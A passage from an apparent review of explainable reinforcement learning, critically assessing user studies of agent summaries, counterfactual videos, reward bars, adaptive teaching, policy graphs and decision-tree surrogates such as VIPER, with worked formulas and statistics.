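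| Components instead of video, highlights | Better (p = 0.018) | Better (p < 0.001) |
| Highlights instead of random states, video | No significant difference | Better (p = 0.002) |
| Highlights instead of random states, components | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Reward components helped in both environments, regardless of how the researchers chose the states. Highlights helped only in Pac-Man, and only when people were not shown reward components. Septon and colleagues suggest that behaviour in the highway environment varies too little for the choice of clips to matter much.

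They also report that combining highlights with reward components seemed to help with agents whose priorities were close together. For the highway agent described above, people were right 55% of the time with highlights and components, 44% with random states and components, 26% with highlight videos and 18% with random videos. For a Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts to normal pills, the figures were 31%, 20%, 30% and 12%, in the same order. There were three possible answers, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time, and even the best group did no better than chance on the Pac-Man agent. Another reason for caution is that the researchers chose these two agents after overall tests had found no benefit from the combination.

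The result for reward components also needs qualification. Participants had to identify which rewards the agent prioritized, and the bars show almost exactly that. Septon and colleagues accept that the method may have been too well suited to the task. The Pac-Man test was also partly circular. A maze contains many normal pills, so an agent can prioritize them even though each is worth little, and the researchers could not infer its priorities from the reward settings. They instead determined the correct answers from the agents' actions and Q-values over several games, and the bars show those same Q-values. In the highway environment, the correct answers came from the reward settings, and the benefit was smaller. The study provides good evidence that laypeople can read the bars, but little evidence about whether they could then predict what the agent would do.

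### Showing where two agents disagree

Amitai and Amir developed an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS that shows a buyer how two rival agents would handle the same situation, which reward bars for one agent and separate highlights videos don't show. One agent, the Leader, plays the game, while the program checks which action the other, the Disagreer, would choose in each state. When their choices differ, the program lets the Disagreer take its chosen action and continue for a few steps (5 in the game Frogger, 10 on the highway). It then returns to the point of disagreement, and the Leader plays on. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which situations come up. The finished video shows both agents on the same screen as their paths diverge.

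Two agents may disagree in thousands of states, so the program has to rank them. Comparing Q-values at the moment of disagreement would be misleading, since two cars might overtake on different sides and end up in the same place. Amitai and Amir compare the last states that the two agents reach instead. They first rescale each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, which allows them to be added together, and take an agent's highest Q-value in a state as its value for that state. The importance of a disagreement is

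| [V_L(s_L) + V_D(s_L)] − [V_L(s_D) + V_D(s_D)] |

where s_L and s_D are the states that the Leader and Disagreer reach, and V_L and V_D are their valuations. Suppose the Leader's frog gets across the road, a state the agents value at 0.9 and 0.8, while the Disagreer's frog is stuck behind a car, which they value at 0.4 and 0.5. The importance is 1.7 − 0.9 = 0.8.

This ranking favours cases where both agents assign a higher value to the same outcome, and it can miss cases where their preferences differ. If one agent values the fast lane at 0.9 and the right-hand lane at 0.5, and the other has the opposite values, each will move to the lane it values more. The two agents' values then add up to 1.4 for each end state, so the importance is zero. The measure is therefore better for finding the more skilful of two agents than for showing how equally skilful agents differ in their preferences,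 which fits the results of the two experiments.

The first experiment used three Frogger agents trained with ordinary Q-learning, not a deep network. An expert averaged 110,000 points, an agent with poor perception of approaching cars 55,000, and an agent with half the expert's training 50,000. The 74 participants saw either disagreements or highlights and chose the better agent in each pair. Those who saw disagreements were right more often for all three pairs. Amitai and Amir plot the percentages without stating them, but describe the differences as substantial. The p-values are about 0.00002 for the two pairs that include the expert (the paper's notation omits a "× 10") and 0.018 for the pair without the expert. The result for that last pair is less convincing because each agent's average comes from only ten games, so the 5,000-point gap between them might be luck.

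People who saw highlights often chose the other agent over the expert. Amitai and Amir trace this to one clip, in which the expert's frog jumps back and forth between logs and, as one participant put it, "seems very indecisive". Different clips might have made highlights look better, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The example still shows why a shared starting point helps. Hopping between logs looks bad on its own, but viewers can judge which frog gets further when they see both start from the same log.

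In the second experiment, 45 people watched both kinds of summary of highway agents, this time trained with deep networks. They judged which of two agents showed more of a trait, such as keeping its distance. Participants did significantly better with disagreements than with highlights for one pair of agents (p = 0.014), mostly because all the highlights of one agent happened to show it in the right-hand lane. They did worse with disagreements on one question about the other pair, though not significantly. Participants had no clear preference between the two methods.

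### Showing what would have happened

The same branching technique works with one agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, which forces the agent to take its second-best action and then lets it drive normally for 7 steps. The video shows the real car, with a red rectangle marking where it would have been. As with disagreements, the program ranks states by the difference between the values the agent assigns to the two final states.

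This method intervenes in the simulator, whereas the action influence model answers "why not" questions using fitted equations. It shows the consequences of the rejected action, but viewers must infer why the agent rejected it. It also works poorly when the agent can easily undo a single odd action. When the researchers selected states by the gap in Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does, the agent usually returned to its original path at once, so the two videos were almost identical. The researchers suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead of just one.

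Two studies tested COViz, reward components and the two combined on three highway agents. In the first, 115 people each saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw all three. After watching four scenarios, participants again judged which rewards mattered more to an agent.

| Explanation | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 31% | Not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward components | 45% | 48% |
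| Both | 64% | 63% |

Combining COViz with reward components was significantly better than using either alone in both studies. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice could explain its advantage there, but the first study did not have this problem and produced nearly the same result. The difference between COViz alone and reward components alone was not significant in either study.

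It is unclear how good the lower figures are. The published example question offers a choice of two rewards, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Amitai and colleagues describe COViz and reward components as better than random, but that would be true only if participants had a third option, as they did in the earlier highway study.

The experiment also can't show that the video of the alternative caused the improvement. Without that video, the bars covered only the action the agent chose, but in the combination they also covered the rejected action. In the invented example above, the bars for "move right" show that the agent expects a lot from the right-hand lane, but only the comparison with "speed up" shows what it gave up. This comparison may have helped people more than the red rectangle did. A group with bars for both actions and no video would have settled the question.

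Participants did not prefer the explanations that helped them most. In the second study, 57% ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last, and one participant called the combination "too confusing". In the first study, the group that saw plain clips had the fewest correct answers but the highest satisfaction, at 5.4 out of 7, though the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

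Another group of methods alters the state to show how the agent's action would change. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) describes a program that generates altered game images in which the agent would choose a different action, and its user study used Pac-Man states chosen by the diverse version of HIGHLIGHTS. In one example, a Space Invaders agent can't see its own laser cannon. The program left the cannon in place even when the altered image was meant to produce the opposite action, which may be a clue that the agent can't see it. *RACCER* (2023) compared its altered states with those of GANterfactual-RL in a study of 153 people. After training on RACCER's examples, participants correctly predicted 76% of the agents' actions.

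### Behaviour and single decisions

Clips are good for showing what an agent tends to do, such as whether it chases ghosts or goes for power pills. They can also help people decide which of two agents plays better, especially if both start from the same state. They are much less useful when different priorities lead to similar behaviour. A car can't reach the right-hand lane without changing lanes, so an agent rewarded for lane changes and one rewarded for driving on the right may look alike in a short video. To tell them apart, people need information about a specific decision, preferably including what the agent expected from the action it rejected.

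Researchers still need to change the scene, as Déletang and colleagues did, to find out which features of it the network responded to. Neither clips nor reward components show this.

How much an explanation reveals also depends on which decision it explains. Amitai and colleagues repeated their study with states sampled by how often the agent encountered them. In the informative states, COViz, reward components and the combination of the two worked about equally well. In the other states, COViz and reward components each did worse than chance, and only the combination beat chance.

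## Choosing demonstrations for what a viewer will infer

A viewer of a short video has to guess what the agent does in the situations the video omits. HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips by the range of the agent's Q-values, regardless of how the viewer will guess. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) instead chooses examples that let a viewer reconstruct as much of the policy as possible. This requires a model of how the viewer generalises, and the paper compares two such models.

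### Copying the agent or inferring its goal

One model of the viewer is imitation learning, in which the viewer expects the agent to do what it did in the most similar example. The other is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the viewer infers the rewards that would explain the agent's behaviour and then predicts what an agent seeking those rewards would do.

Suppose an agent moves on a 5 × 5 grid. The blue square in the centre is worth 10 points and ends the game, each step loses 1 point, and there is a red square directly above the blue one. In one clip, the agent starts at the left end of the middle row and steps right twice, onto the blue square. Both viewers then predict its move from the square just to the right of blue. The copying viewer predicts right, away from the points, because the agent went right in the nearest example, the square on the other side of blue. The goal-inferring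 viewer concludes that the agent's goal is to reach blue and correctly predicts left.

In another clip, the agent starts at the top of the middle column. The path through the red square takes two steps, but the agent goes around on the left in four. The copying viewer learns the agent's move in three more squares. The goal-inferring viewer learns that entering a red square loses the agent at least 2 points, which helps to predict its moves near any red square.

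Single steps from all over the grid are therefore best for a viewer who copies the agent, while a few routes on which the agent gives something up are best for a viewer who infers its goals.

To choose examples for a viewer who predicts by copying, Lage and colleagues link states by similarity and spread the known actions along the links to predict the actions in other states. The program adds one example at a time, always choosing the one that leaves the fewest wrong predictions in the remaining states.

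For a goal-inferring viewer, they treat the reward as a weighted sum of features. Every choice the agent makes then implies that no alternative was better:

w · (μ_chosen − μ_other) ≥ 0

Here w is the list of weights, and μ is the expected discounted total of each feature after a choice. The agent goes around the red square, which takes 4 steps and crosses 0 red squares. The direct route would take 2 steps and cross 1 red square. Without discounting, the condition is −w_red + 2w_step ≥ 0, and since a step is worth −1, red must be worth −2 or less. The program looks for clips that together rule out the same reward functions as the whole policy.

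### The cost of the wrong viewer model

Lage and colleagues tested both models with simulated viewers in three tasks, none of which used a neural network as the agent. In a 9 × 9 grid, an agent moves over tiles of five colours worth between −100 and 100 points. In a small Pac-Man maze, it tries to reach one food pellet without meeting a ghost. In an HIV simulator, it chooses among four combinations of two drugs based on six medical measurements.

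The table shows how often the simulated viewers correctly predicted actions that were not among the examples.

| Task | Examples chosen for | Copying viewer | Goal-inferring viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured grid | Copying | 63% | 20% |
| Coloured grid | Inferring goals | 24% | 91% |
| HIV treatment | Copying | 89% | 44% |
| HIV treatment | Inferring goals | 76% | 91% |

The matched examples do better almost by construction, because the program optimised them for that viewer. The size of the drop in accuracy with mismatched examples is more informative. In the grid, both viewers were close to the 20% expected from guessing among five moves, but in the HIV task the copying viewer lost only 13 points. These figures come from the summaries the researchers later showed to people, which they chose because the mismatch was visible in them. Averages over 75 runs had much the same pattern.

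The main exception was Pac-Man, where the goal-inferring viewer did about as well with examples chosen for copying as with examples chosen for inferring goals. A companion paper, *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019), also reports some summaries that worked fairly well for both viewers in Pac-Man and the HIV task, but none in the coloured grid.

### Which model people use

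In the human study, 147 people saw examples from the coloured grid or the HIV task, chosen for one of the two models. They predicted the agent's action in nine new states and then described how they had decided.

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described some form of copying, such as looking for similar blood values, and only one person described inferring goals. Participants who saw examples chosen for copying were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for those who saw examples chosen for inferring goals (p < 0.001). Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

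In the grid, 27% of participants described inferring goals and 15% described copying, while the other answers were too vague to classify. The choice of examples made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 38% for one set and 37% for the other. People who described inferring goals were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described copying. Inferring goals may not have caused the higher accuracy, because anyone who noticed that the agent heads for blue tiles could both predict its moves well and write down a goal.

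The HIV result supports matching the examples to the viewer, but it rests on one summary of each kind, and the choice of test questions exaggerates the effect of a mismatch. A simulated copying viewer with the wrong examples predicted correctly in 76% of all the remaining states, but in only 33% of the nine that people were tested on. The format also differed, with one group seeing twelve separate states and the other seeing four sequences of three, which probably covered fewer kinds of situation.

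People may copy in the HIV task because planning towards a goal requires knowing what each action does, and the participants did not know how a drug would change the next blood test. Lage and colleagues expected this difficulty and also suggest that familiarity with the task matters.

Later evidence from grid tasks again favours goal inference. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) asked 25 people to explain their predictions about a taxi and a skateboarding robot. Fifteen mostly referred to rewards and costs, and two mostly copied earlier demonstrations. But the lessons were designed for people who infer goals, so they may have encouraged this way of thinking.

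Even in the simple grid, people made inferences that neither model included. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions explained that it responded only to tile colour.

### Critical states and trust

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, start from the decisions a supervisor has to make, which are whether to use a robot at all and when to take control from it. They propose showing what the robot does in its critical states, where a few actions are good and most are much worse. A state counts as critical if

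max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

where t is a threshold. Using the mean makes a single terrible action less important. With the invented Q-values for Pac-Man, the dangerous ghost and the escaping ghost would both score 157.5, whereas the range gave 600 and 220. If Q-values are not available, the program can look for states in which the policy strongly favours a few actions. This works best for agents whose training rewarded them for acting randomly wherever it does little harm, because they are then decisive only when the choice matters.

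The method depends on what the viewer infers, although it does not compute a model of the viewer. Someone who sees a car stop for red lights but never for pedestrians is supposed to conclude that the car does not treat pedestrians as critical, and to be ready to brake themselves.

A study with 72 people tested such inferences in Pong, using sets of critical states that the researchers put together by hand. When a set showed the paddle moving the wrong way, people trusted the policy much less than when all the states were correct (p < 0.0001). When an important state was missing, their trust ratings did not fall. People were slightly more inclined to take control, but this could be chance (p = 0.11). Mistakes seem much easier to notice than omissions. An omission is also weak evidence that the agent doesn't treat a state as critical, because a short summary leaves out many states that it does.

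The main study used two neural networks that steer a car along a simulated highway. Policy A had trained for 10,000 iterations and policy B for 3,000. They crashed at similar rates, once per 700 time steps for A and once per 640 for B, but B failed in some simple traffic situations that A could handle. For each policy, the program recorded 10,000 time steps, kept the most critical 10%, sorted them into ten groups by activity in the network's last hidden layer, and showed the most critical state from each group.

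Sixty people saw either these critical states, randomly chosen states, or one minute of continuous driving. Everyone judged both policies and rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical.

Trust would be well calibrated if people relied on each policy where it drives well and took over where it doesn't. The results only partly show this. People who saw critical states were more inclined to take control from B than from A (p = 0.001), and the other two groups did not make this distinction. But the trust ratings of those who saw critical states favoured A only slightly, and not significantly. The p-value for taking control is also probably too low, because the test treats all 840 answers as independent evidence about the difference between the policies, although each person gave 14 of them.

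Seeing critical states also made people less likely to take control from either policy. Huang and colleagues present this as a benefit, but B gets two of the seven critical situations wrong, and trusting it more in those two is a mistake. Because the analysis combines all seven, it shows that people distinguished the better policy from the worse one, but not that they knew when to intervene.

### Testing the viewer and adapting

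A fixed set of demonstrations cannot correct a viewer who draws the wrong conclusion from it. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, therefore test viewers during the lesson and use their answers to choose what to show next.

In their example, a delivery robot goes two steps out of its way to avoid mud. By the same reasoning as for the red square, the penalty for mud must be at least as large as the penalty for two steps. A viewer might now expect the robot to avoid mud however long the detour is, so the next demonstration shows it driving straight through mud where the detour would take four extra steps. If it crosses only one patch, the penalty for mud is equivalent to at most four steps, and the actual value is three.

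To decide which demonstration would surprise a viewer, the program keeps a large set of beliefs the viewer might hold about the rewards, each with a weight. Beliefs that fit a demonstration or the viewer's test answers gain weight relative to those that don't. After a wrong answer, the program shows the correct route, gives a simple demonstration of the point the viewer missed, and asks another question. If that answer is also wrong, it keeps correcting the viewer and asking questions until the viewer gets one right.

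The study had 206 participants and two grid tasks, one with the delivery robot and a harder one with a skateboard. One group saw only preselected demonstrations, another also had tests with corrections, and a third had the full adaptive lesson. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in all three. Participants then predicted the agent's route in six new grids. The researchers measured regret, the number of points a predicted route would lose compared with the best one.

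Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations only, 0.29 with tests and corrections, and 0.24 with the full lesson. The full lesson therefore reduced regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027), mostly because of the skateboard task. This is good evidence that the full lesson teaches better than demonstrations alone. The evidence that adapting the demonstrations helps is weaker, because tests and corrections produced most of the improvement and the full lesson was not significantly better than they were. Practice with the kind of question used in the final test may explain much of the improvement. Participants did not feel they understood the agent any better after the full lesson.

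Other changes to the lesson have been less successful. Narayan asked some participants to explain their answers and others to correct a wrong route first. None of the predicted effects was significant among the 39 participants, 30 of whom returned for the later test, although the thesis's abstract says the exercises improved retention.

These lessons also assume that the agent's behaviour is optimal for its rewards. If a robot drove through mud because its network failed to recognise the mud, viewers would wrongly infer that mud carries only a small penalty. The grid agents followed optimal policies, so the experiments could not reveal this problem.

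*PPS* (Qian, Huang and Unhelkar, 2024) does not require an optimal agent, because its model of the viewer is a list of complete policies that the agent might be following. The program asks the viewer what the robot will do in states where these policies differ, uses the answers to estimate which policies the viewer believes in, and selects examples that should move the viewer towards the right one. It also allows for viewers who misunderstand an example.

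Estimating what real people believed was difficult. Qian and colleagues described a robot's priorities to 33 people, then quizzed them so that the program could infer from their answers which policy they had in mind. In a rescue task with 24 candidate policies, the program identified the described policy for 12 people and a very similar one for 7 more. In a navigation task with 32 candidates, it identified the described policy for only 2 people and the most similar one for another 12. Some of these errors may come from the participants, who answered only about half of the navigation questions in line with the description.

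In the main experiment, 30 people learned one policy and then another after a supposed software update. Both groups answered quiz questions, but only one group's answers influenced the examples it saw. This design separates the effect of adapting the examples from the effect of practice better than the closed-loop study did. In both tasks, the group with personalised examples scored higher on questions about single actions and about the robot's priorities. Each group had only 15 people, so the result needs a larger replication.

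### Planning what to show

A list of candidate policies is useful only if it contains what the viewer actually believes. In a short paper in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein replace the list with a continuous range of possible rewards. They use Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assigns a probability to each possible reward function and updates it after every demonstration. The value of showing action a in state s is

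P(a | s, true reward) ÷ average P(a | s, reward the viewer may believe in)

If the agent takes an action with probability 0.9 and the viewer expects it with probability 0.3, showing the action earns a score of 3. If the viewer already expects it with probability 0.9, the score is 1. The program plans a sequence of actions to maximise the total score, so it may pass through uninformative states to reach a revealing one.

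The formula can also favour unusual behaviour. If the agent takes an action with probability 0.05 and the viewer expects it with probability 0.01, the action scores 5, which is higher than the score for the agent's usual action in the example above. A viewer who reasons exactly as the model assumes would interpret the demonstration correctly, but a person might mistake a rare action for a typical one.

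Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the method in a small grid with three goals of different value. A simulated viewer estimated all three values more accurately from the planned demonstrations than from the agent's ordinary behaviour. They have not yet compared the method with other ways of choosing demonstrations or tested it on people, and the grid agent was not a neural network.

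## Policies summarised as graphs and decision trees

A graph or a decision tree can cover every situation, because it groups the states and gives an action for each group. Demonstrations, even well-chosen ones, leave viewers to work out what the agent does in situations they don't show. Saulières lists 17 papers that build a tree to imitate an agent and 9 that build a graph.

### Grouping states that have the same future

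*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced the abstract policy graph. Each node is a group of states in which the agent takes the same action and can expect similar results. Each arrow gives the probability that the action leads to another group.

They tested it on invented manufacturing tasks. In a small example, the agent has to make item 1, which requires items 3 and 4. Making item 3 uses up an item 4, and item 4 requires nothing. Item 2 doesn't help. The agent can hold only one of each item and loses 1 point for every action except the last. Starting with nothing, it should make item 4, item 3, another item 4 and then item 1.

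The state is a list of the items the agent has. The program starts with recorded steps, discards any in which the current policy would act differently, and sorts the rest by action. In four of the eight unfinished states, the agent makes item 4. The program then looks for a feature that separates these states into better and worse ones, using the score

I = (V₀ − V₁) × √(p₀p₁)

Here V₀ is the average value (the expected future reward) of the states without the feature, V₁ is the average for those with it, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of each. An agent that is about to make item 4 will lose 3 more points if it doesn't have item 3, and 1 if it does. If the two cases are equally common, the score for item 3 is (−3 + 1) × 0.5 = −1. The score for item 2 is zero. The program splits the group by the feature with the largest score, ignoring the sign, and repeats this until no score exceeds a threshold.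 With a threshold of 0.5, it finds four groups:

| Items the agent has | Action | What the agent has next |
|---|---|---|
| Neither 3 nor 4 | Make item 4 | 4 but not 3 |
| 4 but not 3 | Make item 3 | 3 but not 4 |
| 3 but not 4 | Make item 4 | Both |
| Both | Make item 1 | Finished |

A reader finds the current group and follows the arrows from there. The graph shows that the first item 4 is for making item 3, the second is for making item 1, and item 2 makes no difference. Every arrow has a probability of 1. In tasks with randomness, the program sets an arrow's probability to the share of recorded steps that led from one group to the other.

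Topin and Veloso interpret the score as the expected change in value when the feature changes, and they set the threshold at 1. But √(p₀p₁) is never more than 0.5, so the score is at most half of that change. With a threshold of 1, the program would leave the four "make item 4" states together. The graph would then show the agent making item 3 next half the time and item 1 the other half, even though its plan is fixed.

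The scores also don't quite explain the agent's choice of action. The program sorts states by action first, then scores only what affects the expected reward among states where the agent acts the same way. It therefore never scores the presence of item 4, which determines whether the agent makes item 4 or item 3. A reader can still discover the role of item 4 by checking what the states in each group have in common.

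In tasks with 15 items (32,768 states), the program correctly identified which features were relevant in a state more than 93% of the time after seeing a tenth of the unfinished states. Across tasks with between 32 and about a billion states, the number of groups grew more slowly than the number of items. Predictions of later actions were consistently correct in tasks without randomness, but in tasks with randomness they became less accurate the further ahead they went, partly because the graph uses the same average probabilities for every state in a group.

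The conditions for these results were favourable because value iteration, an exact method for small problems, produced the policies' values without the errors that a neural network's estimates would contain. Topin and Veloso report no tests with people.

### Adding words to the nodes

*CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) builds a similar graph with a plain-language label on each node. Its main example is Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb the hill on the right.

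The program records fewer than 500 steps of the agent's behaviour. It then adds artificial states, spread evenly over the possible range, and trains a decision tree to tell the real states from the artificial ones. The tree's branches mark off regions where real states are common, and each region becomes a node. The program also takes the agent's actions and values into account. Cutting the tree at a lower height merges regions and gives a smaller graph. The program chooses the height that minimises the sum of the error in the values the graph implies, the uncertainty about the action within each node and a penalty for every node.

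A person supplies the descriptions used in the labels, such as "on the left slope" and "moving right slowly", and a test for whether each is true of a state. A node's label includes the descriptions that are true of enough of its states. The program joins descriptions with "and" if they usually occur together, and otherwise with "or". An older method that included only descriptions true of every state in a node produced no label for one of three CartPole nodes.

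In the Mountain Car graph, one node covers the bottom of the valley, where the agent switches between actions. A second covers the high left slope, where the agent usually stops accelerating and lets its momentum carry it across. The graph marks the second node as critical because the agent's choice there is among its most decisive. McCalmon and colleagues take this idea from Huang and colleagues.

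The CAPS evaluation measured fidelity by comparing the agent's actions with the graph's over about 2,000 steps in each of five environments, averaging over ten graphs. In the reported results, CAPS matched or beat Topin and Veloso's graphs and an older type by Zahavy and colleagues in every environment except a simple grid, where Topin and Veloso's method could memorise the action for each state. Fidelity was similar for agents trained with DQN and with PPO.

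The graphs were also tested on 120 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw a picture from Mountain Car, chose the node that matched it and then predicted the agent's next action.

| Graph shown | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not asked | 3% | Not applicable |
| Topin and Veloso | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 42% | 47% | 16% |
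| CAPS | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract gives 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best graph, but these figures cover only the 20 slowest responses in each group. The 70% and 16% in the table cover all responses, and the difference is still large and statistically significant.

The cause of the difference is less clear. The other two graphs had no labels in words, so people had less to help them match a node to the picture. Putting the same labels on all three graphs would have shown whether the way CAPS groups states matters too. Labels may not be the whole explanation, though, because Topin and Veloso's graph was apparently hard to read even for people who knew which node to look at. The researchers revealed the correct node before asking about the action, but only 28% of people with that graph answered correctly, when guessing among three actions would give about 33%.

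The study also used only three moments, which the researchers selected by hand. Its useful result is that people can find their place in a labelled graph and read off the next action, but it does not show whether they could predict a longer stretch of behaviour.

*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) labels each node with the number of steps the agent will need to reach the goal and its probability of failing. Users can then ask what would happen if the agent acted differently in a critical state. After asking three such questions, at least 68.2% of participants became more confident that they understood the agent. Confidence did not predict accuracy well in the Ms. Pac-Man studies, so their increased confidence is weak evidence that they understood the agent better.

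### Training a tree on its own mistakes

A decision tree gives an action for each state but doesn't show where that action leads. Madumal and colleagues used one alongside their causal chains to predict an agent's choices. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) wanted a tree that could replace the network, which is harder. If a tree learns only from the network's own games, it doesn't learn to recover from mistakes that the network never makes. One wrong move can take it into unfamiliar states, where it is likely to make another.

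Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore lets the tree play during training:

1. The network plays several games. In later rounds, the latest tree plays instead.
2. For every state reached, the program records the action the network would choose, and adds it to the records from earlier rounds.
3. The program draws a training set from all these records, picking states with higher weights more often.
4. It trains a new tree on this set and returns to the first step.

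After the last round, the program keeps the tree that performed best in testing. The first two steps come from an earlier algorithm called DAGGER, and the weights are new. The weight of a state is

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the value of the state if the network chooses the action. For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this is the same gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses to select clips. In the corridor game, it is 8 on square 2, where a step left ends the game with 1 point. On square 3, a step left only delays the agent, so the gap is 10 − 8.1 = 1.9. A tree too small to get both squares right will therefore tend to get square 2 right.

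The weight depends on the worst available action, whatever mistake the tree actually makes, so it can overrate easy states just as HIGHLIGHTS does.

In Atari Pong, the original DQN scored a perfect 21. VIPER ran for 80 rounds of 10 games and produced a 769-node tree that also scored 21, while DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAGGER 3,459. This is strong evidence that VIPER's weighting of training states helps in Pong, where the result depends heavily on a few moments.

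In a version of CartPole where the cart also had to move right, a decision tree with a single test kept the pole up for all 200 steps. The tree for a harder task, controlling a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, slightly below the network's 4,189.

### Proving what a tree will do

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can check them mathematically. A tree divides the possible states into regions with straight boundaries, and a program called a solver can check entire regions at once, including states that never came up in a game.

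They demonstrated this in a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. VIPER's 31-node tree played perfectly in tests, but the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. Either adding a rule for such positions to the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed this, and the solver proved that the tree would then never lose. Each check took less than 5 seconds.

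Such a proof needs a mathematical model of the game, which the researchers did not have for Atari Pong, so they could check only how far a state can change before the tree chooses a different action. The check took under 3 seconds per state. For a comparable neural network, a specialised tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The proof for CartPole covers only the first ten time steps and uses simplified physics.

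### What 95% fidelity means over 100 decisions

Researchers usually report fidelity for single decisions, which can make a surrogate look more accurate than it is over a whole game. Suppose a tree matches 95% of an agent's choices and its errors are independent, so that an error at one step makes an error at the next neither more nor less likely. The probability that it matches 100 choices in a row is

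0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. On average, the first mismatch comes at the 20th decision. With 99% fidelity, the probability of matching all 100 is about 37%, and with 99.9% it is about 90%. To match all 100 choices 95% of the time, the tree would need a fidelity of about 99.95%.

In practice, a tree's errors are rarely independent. If it goes wrong only in one unusual situation, it may match the agent throughout most games and fail repeatedly in the rest. A wrong prediction doesn't change the next state when the agent is playing, but when the tree is playing, a wrong move can lead to a state the agent would never have reached, and further errors may follow. A single fidelity figure can't distinguish these cases, so researchers should also report how long the tree and the agent keep making the same moves from the same starting position.

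Not every mismatch is important, however. Bastani and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor that has a large reward just off its left side, through a door near the end, and a slightly smaller reward at the right end. The expert goes left and through the door. In a version with 100 decisions, a policy that always goes left matches the expert on 99 of them but misses the door and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right matches the expert on only one but earns almost as much.

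A policy can therefore have high fidelity and perform badly, or have low fidelity and perform well. Reward matters most if the goal is to replace the network, but understanding how the network behaves requires fidelity, because the policy that always goes right would be a very misleading description of an expert that goes left.

### Later trees, programs and linear rules

VIPER's trees were much smaller than DAGGER's, but *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that they do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't work through a deep VIPER tree themselves, even though a computer can always list the tests that led to an action.

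A tree as large as the 769-node Pong tree is better as a local explanation than as a global one. Every node is either a test with two branches or an endpoint, so the tree has 384 tests and 385 endpoints. Bastani and colleagues limited the depth of their Pong trees to 16, so a reader can trace any one decision in at most 16 tests. To understand the whole policy, the reader would have to take in 385 rules, one for each endpoint.

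Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measure the effort of following one decision separately from the effort of reading the whole policy. They rewrite each policy as a plain program that performs one operation at a time, then use the time it takes to choose an action as a proxy for the first and the program's size as a proxy for the second. This is a sensible way to compare thousands of policies, but a computer's running time is only a rough substitute for a person's effort.

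Kohler and colleagues distilled trained networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, including trees, linear formulas and small neural networks. On classic control tasks such as CartPole, the simpler policies almost always matched the original. On simulated robots and Atari games, they did not match it on average, even with the best training method and even when the Atari policies received object positions instead of pixels. Trees tended to do best on the Atari games and small networks on the control tasks. Kohler and colleagues conclude that no type of policy offers the best balance between readability and performance on every task.

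Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, distil agents into linear policies, which score each action with a weighted sum of the features. Like VIPER, their method accounts for how serious each mistake is. It rewards the linear policy both for choosing actions to which the original agent assigns high value and for keeping its action probabilities close to the agent's. The method needs only a fixed set of recordings, whereas VIPER has to query the network repeatedly.

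In a pole-balancing task with 100 actions, many of which had the same effect, the linear policy earned more reward on average, and more consistently, than one trained only to imitate. This makes sense because copying the exact action doesn't help when several are equally good. In a version of Mountain Car, imitation alone was enough.

The most interesting example is a trading agent that used a large collection of decision trees instead of a neural network. The linear policy amounted to a simple rule that makes money if trading is free: buy when the best available offers to buy cover more units than the best offers to sell, and sell when they cover fewer.

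Dispoto and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned this rule, but it may instead have used a more complicated strategy that the rule approximates well enough to earn a satisfactory profit. A standard measure of feature importance showed that the original agent relied on most of its features, while the rule uses two. Counting how often the agent and the rule made the same trade, especially when the rule was wrong, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

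### Replacing the network or explaining it

The case for surrogates is strongest when the surrogate replaces the network. If a decision tree steers the car, it no longer has to match the network. Engineers can read the tests behind every decision, and a solver can sometimes prove that the tree is safe or find the exact state in which it fails. Engineers can also repair the tree by adding a rule, as Bastani and colleagues did. But the tree performs somewhat worse than the network on harder tasks, and a large tree may still be too long for anyone to read in full.

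If the agent still acts using the network, a proof about the tree provides no guarantee about the network. The tree can still usefully summarise what the network usually does, but Milani and colleagues warn that surrogates may be unreliable in situations unlike those in their training data. People often most want an explanation in those situations.

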